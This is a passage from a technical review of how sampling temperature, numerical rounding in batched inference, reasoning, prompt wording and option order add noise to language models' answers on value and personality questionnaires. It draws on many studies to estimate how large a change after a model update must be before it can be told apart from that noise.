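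At temperature 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half of the questions consistently. Yet its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.3 percentage points across the ten runs, because chance gains on some questions offset chance losses on others. A long test can therefore have a low noise floor even when a large share of its answers would change on a second try. A value test with 40 items averages out much less of this variation.

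The models with about 70 billion parameters answered far more consistently than the small ones, and temperature made little difference to them. A large model puts nearly all of its probability on one option when it has learned the answer to a factual question. This consistency may not extend to questions about values, such as the importance of wealth, because they have no correct answer.

### How 70% and 0.915 can both be right

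The 50-model questionnaire study by Plisiecki and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, the default of the service they used to access the models. They kept the random sampling on purpose, because noise weakens the correlations between items and any common pattern found despite it would be more convincing. Answers to three identical repeated items matched 70.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55, while the models' averages over 35 other repeated items correlated at 0.915.

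The two results cover different sets of questions, and neither set measures values. The three items come from anxiety questionnaires with four answer options. Most of the 35 items appear to come from a questionnaire on mental imagery and inner speech, which was in the data twice under two names. The 70.5% figure pools 50 very different models with one repetition per item, so it doesn't give a noise floor for any single model.

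But the gap between the figures would exist even for a single set of items, because averaging reduces noise. The researchers rescaled the answers to each item to have a variance of 1 across models. A correlation of 0.55 then means that 0.55 of this variance comes from stable differences between models and 0.45 from noise. If the 35 items are equally noisy, averaging over them cuts the noise variance to 0.45/35, or 0.013. The averages will correlate at 0.915 if the stable differences between them have a variance of 0.14, since 0.14/(0.14 + 0.013) is about 0.915. So the second correlation can be high even if models differ only modestly in their averages.

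Under the same assumption, changes in one model over time are harder to detect than the correlation of 0.915 suggests. The noise in the model's average has a standard deviation of √0.013, or 0.11, so a difference between two such averages must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.11, or about 0.31, to be significant. These figures are in units of the spread of single answers across models. If that spread is one point on a five-point scale, the average over 35 items has to move by nearly a third of a point before the change can be distinguished from noise.

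### People and models retested

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with people directly in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*. They gave 60 people a Chinese version of the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 12 five-point items on each of five personality traits, and repeated it after two weeks. The correlations between first and second scores ranged from 0.76 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism. They also ran the questionnaire 100 times on each of four models: ChatGLM3-6B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek and GPT-4o. They calculated the variance of each model's total score on each trait (totals can range from 12 to 60).

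The variances ranged from 1.4 for GPT-4o's conscientiousness to 11.9 for Llama's neuroticism. Wang and colleagues write that the variance of individual people "approached zero" and conclude that the models are significantly less stable than people, but their data do not support this conclusion.

Like the earlier correlations between models, a correlation across people can be high just because the people differ widely. The variance within one model is based on the size of the differences between its own scores, so it doesn't depend on how other models score. Wang and colleagues say they used variance because they regard a model's traits as a distribution rather than as something that continues over time. That is a fair reason to report variance, but it leaves no model result to compare with the human correlations.

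The formula for the standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − *r*), allows the human figures to be compared with the models' variances. If the 60 people's extraversion totals had a standard deviation of 8 points, or two-thirds of a point per item, the observed correlation of 0.889 would give one person's score a standard error of 8 × √0.111, or 2.7 points, and a variance of 7.1. The models' variances for extraversion were 5.1 for ChatGLM3 and GPT-4o, 5.9 for DeepSeek and 10.6 for Llama. On that assumption, three of the four models were steadier than the people.

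A rough conversion in the other direction treats the four models as if they were four people. The variance between their average scores, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a model, estimates the correlation between two rounds of testing.

| Trait | People, two weeks apart | Four models, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
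| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The models do better on four of the five traits, but four models are far too few for a serious estimate, and the high correlations come mainly from the gap between large and small models. For agreeableness, GPT-4o and DeepSeek averaged 57 and 58 points, while the other two averaged 38 and 41. The table mainly shows how easily a correlation can be high despite noise. Llama's agreeableness score, for example, had a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run.

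The variances are useful for planning. The per-item standard deviation of trait scores was 0.10 to 0.19 points on the five-point scale for GPT-4o and 0.24 to 0.29 for Llama. With one run before an update and one after, the significance threshold would be 0.27 to 0.52 points for GPT-4o and 0.67 to 0.80 for Llama. Averaging 100 runs before and 100 after would reduce these thresholds to a tenth of their size.

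ChatGLM3 often refused to answer items in two reworded versions of the questionnaire. The refusals lowered its totals, so part of the variation in those versions reflects missing answers. Wang and colleagues also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the software's sequence of random draws. Resetting the seed before each run should have made the 100 runs nearly identical. They were not, so either the software did not reset it or the setting had little effect. A fixed seed reported in a methods section therefore does not guarantee repeatable answers.

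*Stick to your Role!* (2024) compared models with people on Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The models played fictional characters or real-world personas, held conversations on various topics, and then filled in the questionnaire. Stability was measured as a correlation for both models and people. For the models, this showed whether the characters kept their positions relative to each other from one topic to the next. All the models were less stable than people, including Mixtral 8x7B, the most stable model, even though the comparison favored the models. Using the same kind of statistic for both makes this a better-matched comparison than one between a correlation and a variance. But the conversation changed between measurements, so the result reflects the influence of context and doesn't show how well a model's scores repeat when the prompt stays the same.

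### Spread that does not come from repetition

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026), the largest study of how stable models' questionnaire answers are, has the same limitation. It collected more than two million answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, using the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulation, narcissism and psychopathy. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. For comparison, an answer that moves by one point in a tenth of the runs has a standard deviation of 0.3.

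This figure includes no variation from random sampling, because these experiments ran at temperature zero. The variation came from asking the questions one after another in the same conversation, in 250 different random orders, so that each question followed a different set of earlier questions and answers. Tosato and colleagues note that shuffling produces variation only when the model can see this history. Without it, the prompt for each question is the same in every order. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature zero therefore adds almost no variation, and the 0.3 measures the effect of what came before the question. A study over time can avoid most of this effect by asking each item in its own conversation.

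Reordering the questions probably changes answers that were already close to a tie. The researchers measured each model's uncertainty by its perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability of that answer. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain and 2 when the answer had a 50% chance. Questions with higher perplexity tended to have a larger spread across orders (correlation 0.465). When the probabilities are split 42% to 40%, as in the earlier example, a different preceding question could change the answer from 4 to 3.

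Larger models varied less in this study. Tosato and colleagues point out that larger models also gave more extreme answers, which leaves less room on the scale for variation. A model that always answers 5 on generosity has a noise floor of zero for that item, but the item can't detect an increase in generosity.

Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, report another kind of spread that is easy to mistake for retest noise. Scores from the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) had wider confidence intervals than scores from Value Portrait, which asks models to rate replies to real questions. Averaged over ten models and ten values, the 95% interval was 1.34 points wide for the 40-item PVQ, 0.86 for the 21-item version and 0.72 for Value Portrait.

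The intervals for the PVQ and Value Portrait come from each model's existing answers, with no repeat runs. Items were drawn at random with replacement 1,000 times, and the scores were recalculated each time. The widths therefore show how much a score depends on the choice of items. The 40-item PVQ has about four items per value, and Value Portrait has about 28. If single items varied equally in both, the PVQ interval should be about 2.6 times as wide as Value Portrait's, but it was only 1.9 times as wide. This suggests that Value Portrait's intervals are narrower because it has more items, even though those items vary more among themselves than the PVQ's.

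The 21-item version has only two items for most values, which is too few for this method. Resampling two items can only produce the first twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the interval runs from the lower rating to the higher. If the ratings are equal, it has no width. That may explain why the shorter PVQ appears more precise than the longer one. Its interval was 0.25 points wide for benevolence and 2.4 for conformity.

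In a study that reuses the same portraits, these intervals matter only for claims about the model's values in general.

### Reasoning before the answer

Tosato and colleagues found that, in most cases, models' answers varied more when the models wrote out a chain of reasoning first. The spread was larger with reasoning than without it for Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and it grew as reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high for the open GPT-OSS models. These tests used 250 runs per model, or 70 for Claude, at a temperature of 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at zero.

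Perplexity mostly fell as the spread rose, meaning the model was more certain of each answer even though its answers varied more from run to run. This is possible because the randomness now comes mainly from the reasoning. Suppose half of the reasoning texts lead to a 3 and half to a 4, and by the end of each text the model gives the matching answer a probability of 98%. Each matching answer then has a perplexity of about 1.02, but the answers still split evenly between 3 and 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

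The shortcut described earlier, where researchers read the probabilities of the answer options instead of sampling answers, is less useful for reasoning models. Those probabilities apply only to the answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning, so researchers have to generate many chains to learn the whole distribution.

It is still unclear how much reasoning adds to pure repeat noise, because the question order also changed in these runs. Part of the increase could be greater sensitivity to order. Running the same order many times with reasoning on and off would separate the two effects.

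Madur's experiment comes closer to that design. It asked five models whether an action was permissible in each of 100 moral scenarios, three times in an instant mode and three times in a reasoning mode. The majority answer in each mode counted as the model's verdict. The verdict differed between modes on 1% of the scenarios for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen 3.5.

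Some verdicts would change between two sets of three answers even in the same mode. Madur has no such comparison, but reports that the three answers within a mode disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. That is enough for an estimate. If a model answers "permissible" with probability *p*, its three answers disagree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). The majority is "permissible" with probability

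$$m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

and two independent majorities differ with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*). For an even split, the three answers disagree 75% of the time and two majorities differ 50% of the time. For an 80–20 split, the figures are 48% and 19%. Chance should therefore produce at most two-thirds as many changed verdicts as there are scenarios with disagreement. With seven such scenarios, that is at most 4.7 changes, and about 2.7 if the splits are closer to 80–20.

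Claude and Gemini each changed one verdict, which is well within the noise. GPT-5.5 changed six, slightly above the worst case, so it is unclear whether reasoning had an effect. DeepSeek changed eight and Qwen nine, nearly double the worst case, so reasoning probably changed some of their verdicts. However, both ran at temperature zero, where a small shift in the probabilities is enough to reverse a verdict, so these reversals don't necessarily reflect large changes in judgment.

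Claude also reasoned much less than Qwen, writing an average of 33 tokens, about one long sentence, compared with Qwen's 2,639. A low rate of change for Claude may only mean that it did little reasoning in its reasoning mode.

Madur also asked the models to name the ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, behind each verdict. These labels changed between modes on 9% to 19% of the scenarios. But they also differed among the three answers within a mode on 4% to 22% of the 100 scenarios, so most of the changes between modes could be noise.

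The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the rate of changed verdicts lie above zero for GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, but this does not show that reasoning had an effect. A rate of change cannot be negative, so random variation alone pushes it above zero. It should instead be compared with the rate of change between two sets of answers from the same mode. Ten answers per mode would allow that comparison, and Madur estimates that such a replication would cost about $100.

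## Experiments on the serving system at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, an unchanged model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Rounding in the computers that run the model causes this variation, mostly when two options are almost equally probable. The experiments that isolate this effect used ordinary text or questions about facts, mathematics or code, and none used a value test. The nearest evidence on values comes from Madur's moral scenarios, where the three models that ran at temperature zero seldom changed their verdicts between repeats.

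### Why the order of addition matters

A language model's scores come from adding up thousands of small products, and the computer rounds the results along the way. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The next number after 1 in this format is 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate the problem with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

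1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
2. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, the two orders give the same result.

The order of the additions changes because servers handle many requests at once. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, and small programs called kernels divide the arithmetic among the many cores of a graphics chip (GPU). Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains how the batch size affects the result. A large batch provides enough work for every core to calculate whole sums. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores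 and then adds the partial results. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control.

Yuan and colleagues instead say that the order depends on how the chip schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this because the kernels that language models use to produce text are repeatable. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, also found that Llama 3 8B gave repeatable results on their own GPUs when they switched off the usual speed optimizations, including batching.

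Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small Qwen model's token scores when it processed texts alone and in batches of 8, 16 and 32. Batching changed the gap between the two highest scores at about 54% of positions when the texts were 256 tokens long, but at none when they were 512 tokens long. A researcher who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

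### From a rounding error to a different answer

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured a smallest possible difference of 0.0625 between two bfloat16 scores of the size in their experiment. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on answers 3 and 4 to a five-point value item, and the scores of those two answers differ by 0.0625. Rounding then moves each score by 0.0625.

| | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Answer at temperature 0 | Average at temperature 1 |
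|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request processed alone | 12.0000 | 12.0625 | 48.4% | 51.6% | 4 | 3.52 |
| Request processed in a batch | 12.0625 | 12.0000 | 51.6% | 48.4% | 3 | 3.48 |

The rounding error moves the answer at temperature zero by a full point, but moves the average at temperature 1 by 0.03. If the model favors 4 over 3 by 95% to 5% on an item, the score gap is 2.94, or 47 steps, so the same error would not change the answer.

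Yuan and colleagues found a near-tie of this kind in a real reply. On one hardware set-up, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. These figures imply that the gap between the two words' scores shrank from 0.125 to almost nothing. The model therefore wrote a different word on each set-up, and generated the rest of each reply from different preceding text.

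Batching rarely changes the model's preferred token at any single position. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked 32,640 positions, comparing the preferred token when the model processed a text alone and when it processed the same text in a batch of 32. In float16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bfloat16, the preferred token changed at 62 positions, all among the 4.3% with the smallest gap between the top two tokens. In a comparison of formats on one type of GPU, the preferred token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in FP32.

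The bfloat16 measurements also suggest a rough test for one-token answers. Rounding changed the gap by no more than 0.375 in 99.9% of cases, and a gap of that size corresponds to a split of 59% to 41% between two options. On that system, an item with a wider split would almost never change its answer. The figure comes from one very small model, so a researcher would need to measure it again for any other model.

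Long replies have many more positions at which the preferred token can change. If it changes at 1% of positions, and the positions are independent, about 63% of 100-token replies will contain at least one change.

### Which probabilities move

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured changes in the probabilities themselves, including those too small to alter the text. They gave ten general-knowledge questions to four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, alongside other randomly chosen questions, and repeated each test 50 times. They used three types of Nvidia chip and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. (The paper's abstract gives the wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.)

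The underlying scores varied by similar amounts at every probability. The difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With only two options, the probability of the first is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

and a small shift δ in the gap between the scores changes *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. A shift of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 50% by 3.1 percentage points, one of 80% by 2.0 points and one of 99% by only 0.1.

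The variation was also about the same size in four Gemma models ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that a larger model's arithmetic is no more exact, and that when its answers are steadier, it is because the model is more certain. Rounding could still change a large model's answer to a contested value item on which it is split 52–48. Fu and colleagues tested only knowledge questions, so their results don't show how many value items are this close. A researcher can find out from the probabilities of the answer options, if the system provides them.

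Choosing a particular batch size doesn't seem to reliably reduce variation. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and 64.

### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

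All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged, with 992 going on to say that the physicist was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true. If that token had been the answer to a value item, two runs would have disagreed only 1.6% of the time. Most of the 80 versions must have come from near-ties later in the text.

The laboratory then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, at least for this model and prompt.

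The new kernels were slower. In a separate speed test, a smaller Qwen model on one GPU produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. An improved version took 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models.

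### How far a whole score can move

Yuan and colleagues measured how rounding affects test scores by running four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups. The set-ups covered every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 or 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points, for AIME'24 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems).

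| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If two tokens are almost equally likely early in the chain, a switch between them can change the reasoning that follows, and the length of the first model's AIME replies varied by about 9,000 tokens. The 9-point standard deviation of that model's AIME score is extreme. Deciding each of the 30 problems by an independent coin flip would give about the same figure, 9.1 points, and an estimate from 12 set-ups is uncertain by about a fifth. Still, many value tests are closer in length to AIME than to MATH500,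 and with so few items, such changes average out less.

Averaging many runs at an ordinary temperature gave much steadier scores. At temperature 0.7, the first model's average AIME accuracy had a standard deviation across six set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem, and 0.4 points with 64. Random sampling alone would produce about this much variation. If single answers to a problem had an average variance of 0.1, the standard errors would be 1.4 and 0.7 points. Yuan and colleagues, however, attribute most of the variation to numerical precision.

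Fu and colleagues expect rounding to affect text at ordinary temperatures too. Rounding can change which text a particular run produces without adding to the noise in a score. If the probability of a "yes" varies slightly from run to run around an average of *p*, the variance of single answers is still *p*(1 − *p*). The run variance therefore already includes the effect of rounding if a researcher samples at an ordinary temperature and spreads the runs over normal server conditions. But if all the runs in a wave share the same set-up, they can share a small shift in probability, which more runs will not remove.

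### Identical text and identical answers

Two replies can differ in wording and still give the same answer. Atil and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement at temperature zero, with a fixed random seed. They ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks and counted the questions on which all ten texts matched exactly, and those on which all ten final answers matched. These are some of their results:

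| Model and task | All ten texts identical | All ten answers identical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, humorous changes to names | 0% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, European history | 70.9% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, accounting | 0% | 69.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7.0% |

Answers were less stable on tasks where the models wrote more. Requiring ten matching answers is also strict, because a model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time will give it in all ten runs only 60% of the time.

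The paper's most striking figure is a 72-point gap between Mixtral's best and worst possible accuracy on college mathematics. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. No single run had either score, so the gap is not a difference between two runs. According to the abstract, accuracy varied by up to 15% between actual runs.

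In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) asked models questions about financial regulation, mostly Mexican, and supplied extracts from official documents where a search had found any. When they repeated the questions at temperature zero, the models gave exactly the same text for only 5% to 30% of them. But the verdict on whether the answer was correct changed across three repeats for only 3.1% of the questions with one model and 8.3% with the weakest.

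All of these changes occurred on the 93 or so items whose extracts lacked the full answer, where the weakest model's rate was about 17%. On the other 98 items, the models could copy the answer from the extract, and only their wording varied. Contested value items are probably more like the questions without evidence, although Hu and colleagues tested only regulatory knowledge.

For a free-text value test, the share of identical texts is a poor measure of the noise floor. The useful measure is how often the judge's label changes, which can be low even if no two replies match. On a rating scale with one-digit answers, the text is the answer.

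### What deterministic serving buys

Researchers who run an open-weight model themselves can make its output more repeatable in two ways. The first is to use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. These give the same result each time on the same system, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may still change it. The second is to calculate in FP32, which removes most of the variation between types of GPU. In Yuan and colleagues' test on MATH500, only 2.2% of one model's replies differed between set-ups in FP32, compared with over 90% in bfloat16.

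FP32 takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed. People who use a model through a provider's interface usually have neither option. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note that fixing the random seed usually cannot remove batch effects in such services.

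Repeatable output helps people find software faults and lets others check a result, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the model's distribution of answers. Hydari and Iqbal compare a run with a fixed seed to a single run of a simulation, which anyone can reproduce but is still one draw from the distribution.

Deterministic serving can make the noise floor look lower than it is. A null test that repeats the same prompts with the same settings will show a difference of exactly zero, but a difference after a model update does not necessarily reflect a change in values. An update changes the model's parameters and therefore the scores of all the answer options. The model's answer can then change wherever two options had nearly equal scores, even if the update had nothing to do with values.

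Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's training experiments give some idea of the size of these shifts. They trained small models on an objective meant to widen the gap between the two highest token scores, but an early version reduced the median gap from 1.125 to 0.625, a change of eight bfloat16 steps. The experiment shows that training can shift this gap by more than rounding usually does, though ordinary updates don't target it and may move it less.

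Suppose that four items on a 40-item yes-or-no test are near-ties, and that an update is equally likely to leave each of them at "yes" or "no", whatever the answer was before. The standard error of the difference is then √(4 × 2 × 0.25)/40, or 3.5 points, and the significance threshold is 6.9 points, even though the null test showed no variation. At temperature zero, each reversed item moves the score by 2.5 points. If the researcher instead averages many runs at temperature 1, a shift of 0.125 in the gap on one of these items moves the score by less than 0.1 points.

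## Experiments that change the wording

A model's answer to a value question can change when researchers rephrase the question without changing its meaning. In most models, small changes in phrasing alter few answers. Changing the answer format or the order of the options alters many more, and often shifts them in one direction.

Researchers measure the effect of wording by giving a model several wordings of one item and comparing the answers. The table shows three variants of an item from the Political Compass Test, an online political questionnaire. In all three, the proposition is that the rich pay too much tax.

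| Variant | Opening question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What is your opinion on the following proposition? | 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree |
| Reworded | What is your view on the following proposition? | 1) Strongly disagree 2) Disagree 3) Agree 4) Strongly agree |
| Reversed | What is your opinion on the following proposition? | 1) Strongly agree 2) Agree 3) Disagree 4) Strongly disagree |

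A model that disagrees with the proposition and responds to the content will answer 2, 2 and 3, while one that tends to pick the second option will answer 2 every time, which means "disagree" twice and "agree" once. Most of these experiments use a temperature of zero, so when two answers are nearly tied, a rewording that barely shifts their probabilities can reverse the model's choice.

### Two early studies with opposite conclusions

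In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Only three had checked whether their results were robust in any way other than repeating the same prompts. The test has 62 propositions and no neutral option. It places respondents on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

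The researchers wrote ten versions of the opening question, replacing "opinion" with words such as "view" or "thoughts" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, the two models that most often followed an instruction to pick an option. Mistral's answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5's did on 23. For example, GPT-3.5's answer to the proposition that sex outside marriage is usually immoral was "agree" when the prompt used "thoughts" and "disagree" when it used "view". Both models' scores stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but each model's scores moved farther than the distance between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

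Later that year, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more favorable conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with about five phrasings of each. For example, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" was reworded as "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Across phrasings, models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as, or more consistent than, 81 people who took a similar test.

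Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Röttger and colleagues counted a proposition as contradictory if even one of its ten versions produced an answer on the opposite side from the rest. If one answer differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 possible pairs are on opposite sides, and if the answers split evenly, 25 are. Two versions picked at random would therefore produce opposing answers on 4.5% to 12.5% of the propositions for Mistral and 7% to 21% for GPT-3.5, much less than the 23% and 37% of propositions with any contradiction.

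Moore and colleagues averaged over phrasings and compared the probabilities of the options instead of the top answers. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far a distribution *P* lies from another distribution *C* by comparing both with their midpoint *M*:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k c_k \log\frac{c_k}{m_k}$$

Here *C* is the distribution closest to all the phrasings together. With two options, the paper's score has a maximum of about 0.46, which a model reaches if its probability of support goes from 100% under one phrasing to 0% under another. This maximum matches the square root of the formula above. By the same calculation, a model that supports euthanasia with a probability of 52% under one phrasing and 48% under another scores about 0.01. At temperature zero, Röttger and colleagues would have counted that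 model's answers as a contradiction.

The comparison with people also favors the models, because a person gives only one answer per question. A person who wavers between "yes" and "no" gets the full penalty, while an equally undecided model gets almost none.

The two studies also used different models and questions. When it wasn't told to choose, GPT-3.5 picked an option on only one of the 62 political propositions, so its forced answers may be weak evidence of any settled opinion. Moore and colleagues included uncontroversial topics such as Thanksgiving, and found models more consistent on those than on topics like euthanasia. Both studies' findings could be true of the same model. Röttger and colleagues' count is the better warning for a researcher who takes single answers at temperature zero, while Moore and colleagues' results are more relevant to one who averages many runs or reads the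 probabilities.

### Factual and belief-style questions

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of prompt change at temperature zero. They tested models from four families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on three sets of factual questions and three sets of belief-style questions, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. They measured consistency as the share of an item's variants that produced its most common answer.

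| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Belief-style questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout, such as spacing and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Labels, such as 1 instead of A | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
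| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

The averages are 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style ones. Swapping in near-synonyms affected both about equally, so value questions seem no more sensitive to word choice than factual ones. The gap comes mainly from how the prompt presents the options.

The figure of 0.328 for option order may partly reflect how the answers were compared. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer through each shuffle "when one exists", but belief-style questions have no correct answer. If the analysis compared letters without translating them back into the options they stood for, a model with a steady opinion would look inconsistent. Without option order, the averages are 0.910 and 0.863. Belief-style questions are still less stable, but the gap shrinks from 6 points to under 5.

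Consistency also depends on the number of options, because a model that guesses repeats its answer more often with two options than with six. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying which changes matter most than for measuring how much less stable values are than facts.

### The order of the options

A model might favor the first position or the letter A, and the two preferences are hard to separate because A usually comes first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews work on the question. One experiment moved the letters between positions and found that the letter mattered more. Another found a preference for A in 43 models even with the options in random order. The direction of the bias is still in dispute, but its size is well established. Neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. *GYROval*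 recommends that researchers who see only a provider's text output present the options in several orders.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on value questions. It gave 35 configurations of open-weight models 5,144 situations from four collections, including Value Portrait and DailyDilemmas. In one part of the study, models chose between two responses, and every pair appeared in both orders. A model that chooses by content alone will pick A exactly half the time, because each response is labelled A once and B once.

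Eighteen configurations gave enough usable answers in all four collections, and all of them differed significantly from an even split between A and B. Ten leaned towards A and eight towards B. The leans ranged from 11.4 percentage points towards B to 15.7 towards A, with a median of 2.2 towards A. The median understates the usual size of the effect because leans in opposite directions offset each other.

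These figures are not the share of choices that order reversed. If a model picks A in both orders on a share *a* of the pairs, and B in both orders on a share *b*, then

$$P(\text{A}) - 0.5 = \frac{a - b}{2}$$

so the share of pairs that order reversed, *a* + *b*, is at least twice the lean. For the configuration at +15.7 points, order decided at least 31% of the choices. For one at the median of 2.2, the minimum is about 4%, but the true share could be much higher. A model that always picks A on a fifth of the pairs and always picks B on another fifth has no lean at all, although order decides 40% of its choices.

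The most worrying result for a study over time is that two versions of one model leaned in opposite directions. Chetvergov and colleagues found that IBM's Granite 3.3 8B leaned towards A by 11.0 points, while Granite 4.1 8B leaned away from it by 5.9. If a test always listed the response that declines extra power as option A, replacing version 3.3 with version 4.1 would lower the score by about 17 points even if the two versions had identical preferences. Keeping the prompt the same therefore cancels a bias only if the update doesn't change it.

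Presenting both orders and averaging removes the lean from the score. *CCD-Bench* (2025) applied the same remedy to more options. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with one response for each of ten cultural regions, and rotated the responses so that each region appeared about equally often in each position. Models still favored the first position. For example, the response for Confucian Asia received 15.6% of its selections in that position, compared with 10% for an even spread. But because of the rotation, this bias hardly affected the comparison between regions.

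### The form of the answer

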